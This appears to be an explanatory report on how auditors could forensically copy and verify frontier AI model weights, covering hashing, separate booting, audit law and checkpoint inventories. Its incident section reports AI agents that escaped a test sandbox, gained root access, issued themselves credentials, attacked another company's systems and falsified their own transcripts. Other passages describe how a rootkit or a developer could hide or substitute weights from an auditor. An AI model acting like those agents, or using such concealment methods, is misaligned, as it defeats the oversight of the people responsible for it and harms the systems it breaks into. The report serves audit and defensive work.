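# Offline Forensic Acquisition of Model Weights for Auditing Frontier AI Models

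## What offline acquisition is, and what it would mean for model weights

Offline forensic acquisition means copying data from a computer while its operating system is not running. The examiner starts the machine from separate media, or removes its storage, and reads the disk with software that nobody using the machine could have altered. Investigators developed the technique for personal computers and servers. An auditor of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, might use it to examine a model's stored weights without relying on the developer's running systems.

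### Weights, copies and hashes

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The architecture fixes which calculations happen and in what order, the weights supply the values, and the two together determine how the model responds. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, often with the extra data a developer needs to resume training. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, so developers split large checkpoints into many files, called shards. They may also keep a serving copy, which is loaded to answer users and often uses fewer bits per weight. One model can therefore exist on disk as many sets of files with different contents.

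To a forensic examiner, model weights are files on storage devices. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, catalogued the evidence that AI systems leave behind and found that none of it in their sample cases needed a wholly new acquisition technique. They argue that an AI system is a computer program and leaves its traces where other programs do. For the same reason, most of the vocabulary of disk forensics also applies to model weights.

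In that vocabulary, acquisition means copying digital evidence so that someone can later show the copy is complete and unaltered. The fullest copy is an image, which reproduces a storage device bit for bit, including the areas that hold no current file. When a user deletes a file, the operating system usually just marks the space as free, and the contents stay until something overwrites them. Older data can also survive in the unused end of a file's last block. The 2006 *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a 7 KB file in a 32 KB block, which leaves 25 KB of such space. An image of a developer's disk might therefore contain parts of a deleted checkpoint.

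An operating system has to mount a disk's file system before it can list the files, and mounting can write to the disk even in read-only mode. Examiners therefore prefer to copy the raw device unmounted, through a write blocker, which is hardware or software that lets read commands reach the device and stops write commands. They verify the copy with a hash, a short value computed from the data that, for all practical purposes, changes whenever the data change. In NIST's procedure, the examiner hashes the original before copying, then the copy, then the original again. If all three hashes match, the copy is exact and the copying did not change the original.

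The people who handle the evidence must also keep a chain of custody, which is a record of who held it, when, and what they did with it. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) writes consensus guidance for the field. Under its *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Acquisition* (version 2.1, 2025), the record of each handover should identify the item, name both parties, and give the date, time, and purpose. Neither the custody record nor the three hashes cover the period before acquisition, so they can't show what happened to a file before then.

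SWGDE also distinguishes acquisitions by how much the examiner takes. A physical acquisition duplicates a whole device bit by bit. A logical acquisition copies files and folders, usually through the file system that holds them. A targeted acquisition takes only selected content, by either method. An audit of weights would probably be targeted, since the storage around them is huge and full of material the auditor should not read. However, logical copying of selected files can lose their timestamps and permissions, and it misses deleted checkpoints. SWGDE also warns that its practices may not apply to complex disk arrays, which frontier developers are likely to use.

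### Live and dead acquisition

In a live acquisition, the examiner copies data through the suspect system while it is running, whereas in a dead acquisition that system is not running. *README LIVE*, a note that accompanies the forensic tool Autopsy, counts an analysis as dead when the examiner powers down a suspect machine and boots it from a Linux CD, even though the hardware is still the suspect's. SWGDE calls this forensic boot media acquisition. The separately booted environment is the operating system on the examiner's media.

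Booting separately removes the suspect operating system from the path between the disk and the examiner. When someone lists a directory on a running machine, the listing program calls a shared library, the library calls the kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls access to the hardware), and the kernel reads the disk and passes the names back up. An intruder who has installed a rootkit, software for concealing a break-in, can remove a file name at any of those stages. An examiner can defeat a rootkit in the listing program by bringing a clean copy of the program on a CD, and one in the libraries by compiling that copy to need no shared libraries. Neither step defeats a rootkit in the kernel. Even a tool that reads raw disk sectors and works out the file system for itself has to request those sectors from the kernel. To hide files from such a tool, a rootkit must consistently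 rewrite the file system's structures in the data the kernel returns, which is much harder, though not impossible.

A filter of this kind could in principle hide the directory that holds a second checkpoint, or return the bytes of an approved checkpoint to every program except the one that serves users. The developer under audit could install the filter itself, because it administers the kernels on its own servers.

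The other reason for a separate boot is that a running system keeps changing its own disk. Services write logs, opening a file can update its access time, and copying a file can give it a new creation time. NIST advises against imaging an entire device on a live system, because the contents change constantly and nobody can validate the result. SWGDE uses the term "smear" for the inconsistency that arises when data change during copying. If a training job saved a new checkpoint halfway through a long copy, the auditor could end up with shards from two training steps, which together would be a set of weights that never existed as a model.

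Dead acquisition also has drawbacks. Shutting a machine down interrupts its work and erases its memory, which may hold the only available keys to an encrypted disk. Some machines will not start from outside media. Even with clean boot media, the examiner's tools are never completely separate from the original system, because they still rely on the firmware already in the machine's disk drives.

### Three audit questions

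The usefulness of a good copy depends on which of three separate questions the auditor wants to answer: which weights these are, whether they have changed, or what the model would do.

A file name is weak evidence of which weights a file contains. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how language models develop during training, used public checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B. The researchers hashed the weights in every file before using it and required each training step to have a different hash. One widely mirrored release failed this check because checkpoints with different labels contained identical weights. The researchers had to void their records and switch to a release they had verified. An auditor who relied on labels inside a developer's storage could also mistake one checkpoint for another.

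To find out whether weights have changed, an auditor needs a reference hash that a trusted party recorded earlier. Edwards, McCullough and colleagues (2022), in *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics*, describe the usual defence as a read-only database of hashes for the models in production, which the operator stores offline and regularly compares with the active models. A match is close to conclusive evidence that the weights are unchanged, but a mismatch is weaker evidence of tampering, because saving a checkpoint in another file format or converting it into a serving copy also changes the hashes, even if nobody meant to alter the model's behaviour.

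The number of changed bytes is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a security analysis of the small models that run on Apple's devices, reports an edit of 16 bytes to one stored weight file. On seven of eight test inputs, the model's prediction flipped to a different category with full confidence, and the eighth became an even tie. Reversing signs within 64 bytes of another model's file flipped every test prediction from "Not Engaged" to "Engaged". A hash comparison would have caught both edits immediately but would not have shown their effects, which the researchers found by running the models. Sixteen bytes would be a far smaller share of a frontier model, so these results don't measure how fragile large models are.

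Staeves and colleagues reach a similar division. They paired the questions investigators ask with the evidence that might answer them, and rated each pair. By their ratings, established techniques are enough to determine whether someone replaced a model during deployment. To determine a model's intended purpose and capabilities, investigators can obtain the model and its checkpoints by established means but need new techniques to analyse them. Staeves and colleagues conclude that investigators should often turn to the model only as a last resort, after documents, audit results and version histories. This advice is sensible for a criminal investigator with plenty of other evidence, but less suitable for an auditor, because most of those documents come from the developer and the auditor may need to check whether they describe the real model.

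### AI forensics so far

Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, named the field and defined it as the tools and protocols for extracting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI systems, to a standard that a court would accept. One branch, AI model forensics, covers whether a model is authentic, who made it and with what tools, what its internal values were, and whether it contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. They thought hashing might authenticate a model more reliably than watermarks, which an adversary might tamper with or forge. Their definition assumes that something has already gone wrong, but an audit often takes place before any failure.

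Edwards and colleagues examined the model branch through an imagined case in which a model that advises on surgery starts giving bad recommendations and several patients die. Someone may have replaced the model, poisoned it gradually, or built it to turn malicious later. The cause could also be innocent, such as a library update or a fault in how the system prepares its inputs. The model file's modification date and hash can help show whether it was replaced. They are little help if the model was malicious from the start, because its hash would match the reference. Edwards and colleagues add that when a model is in the cloud, investigators cannot physically seize the evidence and must rely on the provider, which makes the chain of custody less credible. A later taxonomy, *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks* (2026), lists model chain of custody as a separate subfield.

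The nearest thing to a worked example is *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026), a study of three programs that run language models on a personal computer. Murtuza took bit-for-bit images of Windows and Linux virtual machines, installed the programs and downloaded models, then imaged the machines again and compared the results. One of the programs, Ollama, names each weight file after its hash and keeps a manifest of the hashes that make up each model. If the manifest is trustworthy, an examiner can recompute the hashes to show that a specific model was on the machine. But Murtuza excluded shared servers and cloud systems and assumed that the suspect does not use full disk encryption. An auditor at a frontier developer could not rely on either simplification.

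*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, August 2026) provides the broadest framework, organised by what the investigator can reach. White-box access covers the weights and checkpoints, the training data and the process that produced the model. Grey-box access covers the deployment: logs, prompts, records of the tools the model used, and the documents it retrieved. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and outward behaviour. The framework's process model sets out what is achievable at each level of access in each of four phases (collection, preservation, analysis and reporting). An investigator with white-box access can hash and sign the weights, record where they came from, compare them with a known good version and check for backdoors. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that the results of such analysis are indicators, not automatic proof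 of cause.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate their whole scheme with one hypothetical incident. A financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider, with white-box access, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm reaches medium confidence from its logs. The regulator can only probe the model from outside, reaches low confidence, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model. An auditor who acquired the weights would have more access than the regulator but less than the provider, able to examine the model's internals but perhaps not its training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun accept that real access is often fragmented in this way. An acquired checkpoint can offer white-box access in the narrower sense, to the weights and internal activity alone.

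They also rank nine kinds of evidence by how fast each disappears, based on the "order of volatility" that ordinary investigators use to decide what to collect first.

| Rank | Evidence | What recovery depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the AI chips during a computation | Instruments in place beforehand |
| 2 | The full text presented to the model | Logging or interception at the time |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Active capture at the time |
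| 4 | Memory of the host computer | Memory forensics, which handles AI software poorly |
| 5 | Serving logs | Whether the operator kept any |
| 6 | Stores of documents for retrieval | A snapshot before the contents change |
| 7 | Saved records and memory of AI agents | Whether the software records them |
| 8 | Checkpoints and weights | Access: simple for whoever holds them, closed to others |
| 9 | Training data and the model's lineage | Access, usually through the original developer |

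Weights are in the eighth row, among the evidence that is most stable and hardest for outsiders to reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe this pattern as an inversion, in which the provider usually keeps the evidence that lasts longest and often explains most, while the people who first notice harm have access mainly to traces that vanish. The stability of weights gives an auditor time to shut a machine down and copy it carefully, as long as the developer does not delete or replace the files first. However, the shutdown destroys the evidence in the top four rows, and the first row includes the most direct evidence of which weights the machine was running.

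Dehghantanha and Homayoun wrote their workflow for investigations after an incident. They treat auditing as a neighbouring field and describe the workflow as "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". No published procedure appears to exist for acquiring a frontier model's weights from a separately booted environment. The procedure in the following sections combines established forensic practice with machine-learning research, and no published trial has tested the combination.

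## Deciding whether the method fits the audit, and who can authorise it

An auditor will usually find it easier to ask the developer for a copy of a model's weights, or just a hash, than to acquire the weights offline. Offline acquisition takes machines out of service, erases their memory and requires control over how they boot. It is worth doing only if someone may have interfered with what the developer would supply, and if a separate boot would defeat that interference. The auditor also needs the authority to insist on it.

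### Three situations

In the simplest case, an intruder has broken into an honest developer's systems, and both the developer and the auditor want to know whether the weights are intact. If the intruder controls the server's kernel, the developer might compute a false match and report it in good faith. A separate boot avoids that problem, but the auditor still needs a reference hash that the developer recorded before the break-in and stored out of the intruder's reach. A developer with such a hash and a matching backup can reload the backup on clean machines and resume service. It needs to acquire the suspect copy only to find out what the intruder did.

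It is harder to audit a developer that may hand over the wrong weights. The developer's own hash proves little, because the developer can hash any file it likes. A separate boot rules out a doctored kernel and might reveal checkpoints that the developer did not mention. But a dishonest developer can still put the wrong checkpoint on the disk before the auditor arrives, or lead the auditor to the wrong machine, so an exact copy doesn't prove that the auditor has the right model.

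Frontier companies keep portfolios of models, including internal research models, variants for particular customers and preview builds (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026), so the developer has plenty to choose from. An audit can reach a correct finding about one model and miss a riskier one. Against such a developer, a separate boot adds much only if the auditor chooses the machines, preferably at short notice, and can show that the copy matches the model in use.

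In the remaining situation, AI agents (models that act through software tools) have gained administrator rights on the machines that hold the evidence. As with a human intruder, the developer may be a victim whose own tools now give it false information. But the agents run on the developer's hardware, they may try to alter records of their own behaviour, and the developer may be using the same models to investigate them. A separate boot stops everything that was running on the machine, so no agent there can interfere with the copying. It does not stop agents on other machines that hold credentials for the same storage, so the auditor has to cut those machines' connections to the storage before starting the copy. The auditor also has to keep the reference hashes somewhere that the agents could never write to.

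### The incident of July 2026

OpenAI faced this last situation in July 2026. According to its technical report on the incident, it was measuring its models' hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, in a test environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. They escaped the test environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

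The agents also attacked OpenAI's research environment. On July 9, two of them separately gained root access (full control of an operating system) on the virtual machines around their test sandboxes. On July 19, agents gained root access to an underlying server. In a separate run that day, agents based on a different internal model became administrators of a cluster, a group of machines managed together. They found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to issue themselves new credentials. Because they could do this at will, they did not need to keep a hidden program running, and an auditor who wiped or separately booted one server would not have ended their access.

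OpenAI did not report any access to model weights in these attacks. Even so, a hash computed on one of those machines would have been poor evidence that the weights were intact.

OpenAI's priority was containment. After an alert on July 19, it reimaged the servers it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the cluster and its storage. Reimaging means wiping a machine and reinstalling its software, which is nearly the opposite of taking a forensic image. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down the workloads that used the research model's family and locked down the family's weights. On July 29, it shut down one more checkpoint from the family, which had been in light use. It also moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying them, which normally means encrypting them under new keys.

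These steps made sense for containment, but wiping a server destroys evidence, and moving a checkpoint separates it from its original environment. OpenAI does not mention copying the servers' disks before it wiped them. It had taken more care on July 5. After discovering that agents had taken over an internal service for distributing software packages, it took the service offline and preserved its storage.

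The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their seven agreed questions covered the period from June 26 to July 13 and excluded the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure and the quality of OpenAI's response. They could request data but could not take it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

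METR worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and from a dump of an unauthorised message board on which roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI supplied both. To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor can sometimes check a developer's evidence without examining its disks, by comparing two records of the same events.

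The check has limits when agents may have altered the records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so that the record showed a different command from the one that had run. All the cases it found were small tests, and it found none that hid a larger scheme. OpenAI states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile, but they may both be true if the information was already false when the system recorded it and nobody edited the logs afterwards. A forensic copy would then have reproduced the false information exactly.

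The analysis had another weakness. The transcripts were so long that METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule this out.

### What an early acquisition would have preserved

If an auditor had imaged the compromised servers on July 19 or 20, before OpenAI wiped them, the images would have kept any programs and files the agents left on those disks, and perhaps some they had deleted. If checkpoints were stored there, the auditor would also have had their hashes, timestamps and locations from before they were moved to restricted storage. Later investigators could then have checked whether any checkpoint OpenAI showed them was the one in place during the incident. The auditor would also have needed the encryption keys, because an encrypted image could become unreadable if OpenAI changed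 the keys and discarded the old ones.

The message board shows why timing matters. When OpenAI collected the dump on July 20, agents already had administrator rights on a cluster that ran the service behind the board. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had deleted or edited much, but could not exclude it. An image taken on July 18 would have removed most of that doubt, but nobody was likely to take one then because the alert that triggered OpenAI's response came a day later. The discovery on July 5 was a better opportunity, but the agents had not yet set up this board.

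An auditor who imaged only the servers on OpenAI's list would probably have missed the checkpoint that the company shut down on July 29, because OpenAI itself needed six more days to identify it.

The weights would also have left the most important questions open. Without an earlier reference hash, an auditor could not have told whether the agents had changed the weights. METR learned why the agents joined the attack by reading their recorded reasoning, and weights do not store conversations. Finding out whether the model would behave this way again requires experiments on a running copy. OpenAI still had the weights for such experiments, but the investigators lacked permission to use them. An auditor with a forensic copy would also have needed the right to run it.

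### What an auditor can demand

An auditor has no power over a frontier developer comparable to that of police, who can seize a suspect's computer with a warrant. None of the main laws and commitments on frontier AI clearly creates such a power.

Of the laws already in force, the EU AI Act comes closest to authorising this kind of acquisition. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the provider's documents do not settle the matter, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this. It can request access through an API (the interface through which other software sends a model requests) or by further technical means, including access to source code. The article does not mention weights, but "technical means" is broad enough for the Commission to argue that it covers them. A provider that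 refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, shortly after the July incident. They belong to the Commission, and a private auditor cannot invoke them. Article 2 also excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so the Act might not have applied to the research model that drove the attack.

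California's SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law does not require audits or give outsiders access to anything. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) add in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the July incident did not even trigger the duty to report. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers mainly death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were being evaluated at the time.

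The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would go much further. It would require an annual compliance audit of every developer that, over three years, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would get timely access to all "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. That wording could cover weights, but the bill defines "model weight" elsewhere and never mentions weights in the access clauses. The same clause would let the developer restrict copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. An auditor might therefore be able to boot a server and hash the weights on site, but not make or remove an image.

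Developers with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. This organisation would be in a stronger position because the developer could impose only reasonable security rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, and denying access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. A federal official could also order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, such incidents include any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt, so the July incident would probably have qualified.

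None of this is law yet. Members introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to committee the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a nearer deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed it on September 29, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, with standards for internal controls to follow in January. The auditors are therefore due before the standards they will presumably check. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution"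 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Because the Accord is voluntary, the auditors' access will depend on what each company puts in the contract.

For now, an auditor can boot a developer's machines only if the developer agrees. It is best to get that agreement before anything goes wrong. A contract could settle who chooses the machines, who controls the restart, whether the auditor may keep a copy, and whether the developer must wait for an image before it wipes a compromised server. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason, as existing standards for financial audits allow.

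### How much assurance the audit needs

Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which can help decide how much access a contract should provide. The levels describe how far others can rely on an audit's conclusions, and they differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

An AAL-1 audit typically lasts from a few weeks to a few months and examines one system. The auditor tests several versions of the model through an API, reads a limited set of internal documents and largely accepts what the company says. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that such an audit costs between $300,000 and $600,000. It can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, but it cannot detect deliberate concealment. Offline acquisition is not appropriate at this level, because an auditor who accepts the company's word about its organisation and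 training gains little by refusing to trust its operating system kernel.

An AAL-2 audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor repeats some of the company's own evaluations, interviews staff and sees part of the model's internals. The auditor also checks that the audited model is the deployed one by comparing statistical signatures of their behaviour. At this level the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them, so a hash that the company computes while the auditor watches would normally be enough.

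AAL-3 gives auditors white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring over several years and the authority to examine any part of the company. The main remaining assumption is that the monitoring works as intended. Someone who had compromised the monitored machines could defeat the monitoring. An occasional separate boot would test for this directly. Full acquisition would make sense when the monitoring produced a result nobody could explain.

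AAL-4 is for auditors who have to assume that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms control treaty. Their methods for this level include inspection of model weights, short-notice visits to facilities, tamper-evident logs and hardware tests. They do not list offline acquisition at any level, but it fits best here because the auditors could choose the machines without warning and check the firmware that a separate boot has to trust. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-4 infeasible and thought it might be ready in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They put the cost of AAL-3 or AAL-4 at several million dollars a year.

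The levels are a good guide to the risk that a company deceives its auditor, but a poor guide to the other two situations. During an AAL-1 audit, an honest developer can still find an intruder, or its own agents, in control of its servers. It would then have good reason to request an unplanned acquisition.

The following table brings these considerations together by audit question.

| Audit question | Cheapest adequate method | When offline acquisition is worth the disruption |
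|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Tests through an API, with safeguards off | Not for this question alone |
| Are these the approved weights? | A hash, which the auditor watches the developer compute and compares with a reference hash held elsewhere | Someone else may control the machine that computes the hash |
| Did an intruder or an agent change the weights? | The same comparison on a clean machine; a matching backup if the aim is only to resume service | The developer needs to know what happened and has not yet wiped the machine |
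| Did the developer hand over the weights it deploys? | Statistical comparison of the copy with the live service | The comparison fails or is impossible, and the auditor can choose the machines |
| Does the developer have undisclosed checkpoints? | Storage inventories, records of computing use and staff interviews | The records conflict and point to particular storage |
| What did the agents do, and why? | Transcripts and logs, which the auditor checks against each other | Agents had administrator rights where the logs are stored |

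## Finding every copy of the checkpoint

An auditor with permission to copy a model's weights still has to find them. A suspect's laptop usually has one disk that an examiner can carry away, but a frontier developer keeps its weights on storage systems with thousands of drives. There are further copies on training machines, on the servers that answer users, and sometimes with an outside cloud provider. Before choosing a machine to boot, the auditor must list these copies and decide which ones the audit covers.

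### How large a checkpoint is

File size is a useful first clue to what a file contains. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) lists several versions of Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, at 1.0 trillion parameters. Each parameter is one weight, so at 2 bytes per weight, the weights of a model this size take up 2 TB.

A checkpoint for resuming training is seven times the size of the 2-byte weights alone. Training software usually also keeps a more precise 4-byte master copy of every weight, because many updates are too small to register in 2 bytes. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, keeps two 4-byte running averages per weight and uses them to set the next update. The total is 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for a trillion-parameter model.

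Published sizes are close to this. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, gives 980 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, or exactly 14 bytes per parameter. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, gives 15 TB for the checkpoint in its one-trillion-parameter storage test and attributes 13.2 TB of that to the optimiser. Slides from OpenSFS (2026), a group that supports storage software for supercomputers, give 18 TB for the same test. Lockwood, a storage specialist, assumes 16 bytes per parameter. An auditor who searches by size should therefore allow a wide margin around 14 TB.

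Copies for serving users are smaller. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a model with 753 billion parameters takes about 1.5 TB at 2 bytes each and about 465 GB as a 4-bit serving copy. The 4-bit copy is more than a quarter the original size because each block of 4-bit numbers needs a scaling factor and some parts of the model stay in a larger format. At the same ratio, the trillion-parameter model would shrink to about 0.6 TB.

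Total file size can also reveal an incomplete or mislabelled set of files. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has 379.167 billion parameters, although its name gives the count as 375 billion. At 2 bytes each, the parameters take up 758 GB, which matches the published size of the final weights. A much smaller total would suggest missing shards or a format that uses fewer bytes per parameter.

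### Where the copies are

During training, most checkpoints go to a distributed file system, which presents the drives of many servers as one set of folders. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's file system, Tectonic, provided 240 PB of storage across 7,500 servers for training Llama 3 405B. The training used up to 16,000 GPUs. At each checkpoint, every GPU saved its own part of the model's state, which was between 1 MB and 4 GB.

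*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes 3FS, a file system built by the Chinese company DeepSeek. 3FS ran on 180 storage servers with 16 drives each. It cuts every file into chunks and assigns them in turn to a series of chains. A chain is a group of storage areas that hold identical data, and each drive belongs to several chains. A separate database, distributed over several machines, records each file's name, size and location.

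A drive from one of these servers would therefore hold fragments of many unrelated files, and an examiner would need the database to reassemble a checkpoint. Imaging all 2,880 drives would require copying about 44 PB to obtain 14 TB. The images could also contain material derived from users' prompts, because DeepSeek built a cache for its chat service on top of 3FS. Other developers also mix their data. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-GPU cluster in which checkpoints and training data share one 2 PiB store.

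The practical alternative is to copy the checkpoint's files through the file system. The auditor then depends on the database and the storage servers to return the right chunks, even if one machine runs a clean operating system.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, stores hundreds of petabytes in a file system, HDFS. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains that each training process writes separate files for the model, the optimiser and other state, and one global file records where every piece belongs. If 1,024 processes saved the example checkpoint, as in the MLCommons test, they would produce at least 3,072 files plus the global file. ByteDance keeps all its checkpoint files so that engineers can trace problems, but moves older ones from solid-state drives to cheaper hard drives. A file's path stays the same when it moves, so the auditor can't tell from the path which hardware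 holds the data.

Routine work creates more copies of a checkpoint. A job that uses a different number of GPUs needs the checkpoint sharded differently. Wan and colleagues counted nearly 35,000 such cases on ByteDance's platform in six months, more than half of them for evaluations. ByteDance used to run a separate job that downloaded the checkpoint, resharded it and uploaded the result. Each of these jobs left another set of files with the same weights but different hashes.

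Some copies never reach the central file system. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that saves checkpoints to the training machines' main memory and solid-state drives, partly to avoid failures in remote storage. Each machine also backs up part of another machine's state. A catalogue of the central file system would not list these copies, and a reboot would erase the parts in memory.

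Developers also use object storage, which keeps each file under a unique name in a large pool, often run by a cloud company. The *K2-Horizon* team ran a scheduled job that copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's object store in case the cluster's storage failed. An auditor who examined only the cluster would have missed those backups.

Finally, the servers that answer users need fast access to the weights. *ServerlessLLM* (2024) proposes storing models on the servers' own drives so they load faster. Once loaded, the weights occupy the memory of many GPUs. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a deployment on 96 GPUs in 12 servers. The serving program vLLM can move groups of weights between GPUs while the model is running, so their location in memory may change from hour to hour.

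### Which version the audit is about

The copies above may contain different models. The main kinds are these, with sizes for the trillion-parameter example:

| Kind of copy | Approximate size | What the auditor should know |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate training checkpoint | 14 TB | There may be dozens, and nobody may ever have deployed them |
| Final weights | 2 TB | The usual source of the serving copies |
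| Fine-tuned derivative (the result of further training) | 2 TB | Same size and structure as the final weights, but possibly very different behaviour |
| Adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies a model) | A small fraction of 2 TB | Useless without its base model, and easy to miss in a search for large files |
| 8-bit serving copy | 1 TB | Rounded, so its hashes differ from those of the final weights |
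| 4-bit serving copy | 0.6 TB | Rounded further |

*K2-Horizon* shows how many versions one project can produce. Its release contains 380 checkpoints and 23 serving copies in smaller formats for six models. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 training steps and later removed most, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. The largest model's main training took 450,000 steps, which implies about 1,800 saves and 90 long-term checkpoints. For the trillion-parameter example, 90 full checkpoints would fill 1.26 PB.

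A checkpoint's label may not identify it uniquely. The largest K2-Horizon model had two main training phases, and the step counter restarted at the second, so "step 100,000" could mean either of two checkpoints. The team also rewound the run 40 times by more than one checkpoint interval, usually because the training error had jumped. Each time, training repeated the same step numbers, so an abandoned checkpoint and its replacement could have the same label.

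The team later averaged four checkpoints to start the next stage of training, then trained five specialist versions and merged them into one model. Some published test scores for two smaller models come from later checkpoints than the rest. An auditor who asked for "the model behind the published results" would need more than one set of weights.

A family name is even less precise. OpenAI says one model in its July 2026 incident belongs to the same family as its forthcoming Astra but differs in its post-training, the later stages of training that shape much of a model's behaviour.

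Which version the auditor should copy depends on the audit question. For a check before release, the auditor needs the exact serving copy that users will reach and the final weights it came from. After an incident, the auditor needs the version that was running at the time, which deployment records should identify. If the question is whether training broke a rule, the intermediate checkpoints matter most. If an adapter was active, the auditor needs both the adapter and its base model.

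The auditor should then specify the target by its training run and branch, stage and step, any later fine-tuning or merging, number format, adapters, and dates of use. Different number formats should count as different targets. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), for example, treats the 8-bit and 4-bit releases of a model as separate checkpoints in its tests.

### Building the inventory

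SWGDE's general guidance is a reasonable basis for the inventory of checkpoint copies. It advises examiners to preview possible sources before copying data, and to collect the logs, encryption keys and other information needed to understand it. It also warns that keys may be in a company-wide management system rather than on the machine.

1. The developer suspends automatic deletion. Otherwise routine clean-up could remove checkpoints while the auditor is still counting them, since DeepSeek, for example, typically saved one every five minutes.
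2. The auditor exports the catalogue of every storage system, including backups, snapshots and object stores. The export should give each file's path, size, dates and owner, along with any earlier or deleted versions that the system retains.
3. From the job scheduler, the auditor lists every job that read or wrote weights, whether for training, fine-tuning, merging, conversion, evaluation or serving. Each input and output path should lead to a file in the catalogue or to a record of its deletion.
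4. Access logs show which accounts and machines read large parts of a checkpoint, and sometimes where they sent the data.
5. Key-management records show which keys protect the checkpoints and which machines asked to use them.
6. The auditor follows up every mismatch, adds any new location to the list, and repeats the comparison until it turns up nothing more.

A model may be spread across several folders. *LayerCheck* (2026) tests a method that saves only some of a model's layers at a time, and *TierCheck* (2026) tests one that stores a full checkpoint followed by a series of changes. Both are research systems, but a developer might use something similar. The auditor would then have to list every folder that contributes to the target, because any single folder could be incomplete or out of date.

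The cross-checks are the most valuable part of the procedure. Someone who hides a checkpoint has to remove it consistently from records that different systems keep for different purposes. But most mismatches will have a dull explanation:

| Mismatch | How a hidden copy could cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A job wrote to a path that is not in the catalogue | Someone moved the checkpoint or removed its entry | Routine clean-up deleted it |
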